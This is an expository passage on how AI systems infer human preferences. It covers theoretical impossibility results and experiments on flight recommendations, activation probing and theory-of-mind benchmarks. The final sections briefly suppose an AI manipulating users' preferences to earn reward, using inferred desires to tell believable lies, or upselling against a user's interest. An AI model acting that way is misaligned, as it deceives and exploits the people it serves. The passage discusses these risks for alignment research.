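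p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's policy π perfectly still can't rule out any reward function R from behaviour alone, because for every R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof that this doesn't help has three main steps:

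1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π. A program for any pair that fits is therefore, with a short addition, also a program for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn π into several absurd pairs. These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

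Evans and colleagues mention a woman who smokes every day but wishes she could stop. Each row below is consistent with everything she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly, except that she gives in to cravings |
| To be unhealthy | With the planner above, reversed |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that takes no account of wants |
| To do whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly |
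| To avoid whatever she does at each moment | As badly as possible |

Most people would give the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex than the last three, because a program for it has to specify how strong each craving or bias is in each situation. They present this claim as a conjecture supported by examples. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a very strange language in which the true explanation is a single character.

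People do distinguish one another's values from their mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, called normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine. Evans and colleagues' model of temptation is one example. Another is the assumption that agents have limited foresight, which let Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify the gem an agent wanted after it had wasted its only key. Preferences can therefore be inferred, but the results depend on assumptions about people that more observation can't confirm.

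### Unlimited data about one person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion less formally in 2015. He sees promise in a system that observes someone, infers what she wants and helps her get it, but such a system must separate her values from her errors. To isolate that difficulty, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any series of observations. He argues that even then, nobody knows how to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants.

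Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of the smoker predicts every cigarette, and a system that imitates the model will do no better than she does. To do better, the system needs a way to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't provide one. Most existing methods treat mistakes as random noise. Christiano doubts that describing people's real imperfections is any easier than describing everything they do.

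Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because the table already includes her answers and she may be wrong about herself. A comment on the essay suggests that the system should protect her ability to choose when a preference is unclear. This makes a wrong inference less harmful but doesn't make it less likely.

Christiano's argument is weaker than a proof because it rests partly on the lack of progress at the time. He accepts that simple assumptions about human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for tasks such as designing a city. Looking for a plate in a kitchen, as people do in MMToM-QA, is about as narrow as driving, so a model that infers goals perfectly in that benchmark could still be a poor judge of whether someone would be happier in another job.

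### Learning what people want from what they say

Language models learn from text in which people often describe what they want, what they regret and which of their friends' choices they think were foolish. This may give the models many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. A model trained on thousands of accounts of trying to give up smoking has evidence for the first row of the table that a record of cigarettes smoked could not provide. Using that evidence still requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is also a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one.

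How someone asks for something can also be evidence of why she wants it. If a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it happens to be expensive, her wording suggests that she cares about the airline, whereas her choice alone might suggest that she likes expensive flights.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested this with a flight-booking game for pairs of online workers. One player received secret preferences about eight features, such as airline and price. Each round showed both players three new flights. In the first round, the first player described the flight that best fit those preferences in their own words. In later rounds, the second player could choose a flight immediately or ask for another description. Choosing correctly without one earned more points, so the first player had a reason to reveal general preferences. The 813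 games produced 2,568 descriptions.

They then built a program that assumes people choose their words both to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences for later. It updates its estimate of the preferences after each request. They tested whether it could pick the best flight for the same person from each of 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would score 33%.

| Evidence the program used | Correct choices (%) |
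|---|---|
| Only the flight that the request referred to | 52.8 |
| Only what the wording revealed about preferences | 57.8 |
| Both | 59.1 |

For comparison, a program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the rest, would score 60.2%. The wording of people's requests helped most in the early rounds. People kept mentioning the same few strong likes and dislikes, so their later requests added less, while each new choice of flight gave evidence about all the features.

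The comparison probably understates what choices can reveal. The program had to infer from each request which flight the person meant, and the component that did this was right only 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tested the program on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best, and had assigned the players their preferences. People describing their own preferences may be less clear.

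### Learning preferences from repeated choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of this task without the requests. A simulated traveller has one of 624 possible sets of fixed preferences about four features of a flight, such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. They compared language models with an ideal observer, a program that keeps a probability for each set of preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule.

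They also trained two versions of some of the models, one on the correct answers and the other on the ideal observer's recommendations, including its wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights.

| Who recommended | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
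| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal observer | 57 | 76 |
| Ideal observer | 58 | 81 |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first choice. People improved more than most of these models but remained far below the ideal observer. The ideal observer's mistaken guesses worked better for training than the correct answers, probably because the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences no one could know yet, whereas the ideal observer's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Training Gemma on the ideal observer's flight recommendations also improved its performance on other tasks, raising its score from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

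Qiu and colleagues then asked 500 people to state their own flight preferences and choose among real sets of options. All the systems, including the ideal observer, did much worse than they had with simulated travellers, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had just stated. The untrained models did well after seeing a single choice but didn't improve after that. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how predictable people's preferences are. Google Research's summary of the study, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describes models falling back on rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

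A model can learn from text what most travellers want without learning to identify the one who will pay more for a later departure. Tests of preference inference should include people with unusual tastes, since a model can score well on people with common tastes without learning anything about the individual.

### Knowing a preference and using it

A model can infer a preference and then fail to act on it. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, and had a program calculate recommendations from the ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than those the models made directly.

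In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside the two trained versions of Gemma. They used linear probes to read each model's estimate of the traveller's preferences from its activations, then calculated a recommendation from that estimate. The table shows how often the recommendations agreed with the ideal observer's.

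| Model trained on | Its own recommendations (%) | Calculated from the probes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal observer | 84 | 86 |
| Correct answers | 69 | 78 |

The model trained on correct answers seems to encode more about the traveller than it uses. Part of the nine-point difference may come from the probes, because Tsvilodub and colleagues trained them to reproduce the ideal observer's estimates.

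Changing the activations gives better evidence. The researchers inserted a strong like or dislike for one feature and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the model trained on the ideal observer was right 77% of the time and the other model 52%, close to chance.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar gap for beliefs. Models answered three questions about each of 1,147 short stories like the one about the shopper with the mouldy crisps. The second question offers two actions, such as paying for the crisps or reporting the mould. Before the third, the model is told that the shopper paid. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

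| Model | Is she aware? (%) | What will she do? (%) | Was it reasonable? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know the crucial fact, but more than a third of the time it predicted that she would act as if she did. The last question is ambiguous, because "reasonable" could mean sensible given what she knew or given the facts, but the question about what she will do doesn't have this problem.

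Models did much better when reminded of their own answer about what the character was aware of. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what the character would do and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o still reached only 42.2% on judging behaviour. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

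Gu and colleagues tested awareness, so their scores don't show how well models use desires. But their reminders worked much like Qiu and colleagues' ratings. In both cases, the model had the right information, and either the model or a program used it better once the model had stated it. A developer could therefore have an assistant write down what it thinks the user wants before it recommends anything. A tester should ask for both the preference and the recommendation, because a model can get one right and the other wrong.

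### Using a preference and caring about it

A system can also infer what someone wants and act on that inference in a way that harms them. In MuMA-ToM, Jessica has to know that Kevin wants a magazine in order to send him to the wrong cabinet. Sterling, Chandra and Jara-Ettinger propose that people tailor lies to what their listeners want to hear, because they expect wishful thinking to make those lies easier to believe. Such a liar would be more effective with a better understanding of the listener's desires.

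*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that to care about people's preferences in themselves, a system needs second-order preferences, or preferences about preferences. For example, it would have to want the woman in the kitchen to get what she wants, whatever that is. The paper also warns that alignment methods usually treat people's preferences as fixed, which can give a system an incentive to manipulate them. A system rewarded for satisfying users may do just as well by persuading the woman to want crisps as by finding her wine.

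Questions about goals can't measure this kind of concern, because a helpful assistant and a manipulative one would both answer them correctly. A tester would have to put the system in situations where serving the user conflicts with another goal it has been trained or told to pursue, such as selling a more expensive flight, and see what it does.

A system that satisfies people's preferences may still not be good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives three reasons not to rely on the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour. People want some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are better treated as evidence of people's values and reasons than as the target of alignment.

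De Font-Reaulx's last example is a smoker who, unlike the one who wishes to stop, is content to smoke because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. A system could correctly infer that he wants a cigarette and still have to decide whether to help him get one. To consider what he would want with accurate information, it has to infer what he believes about smoking as well as what he wants.
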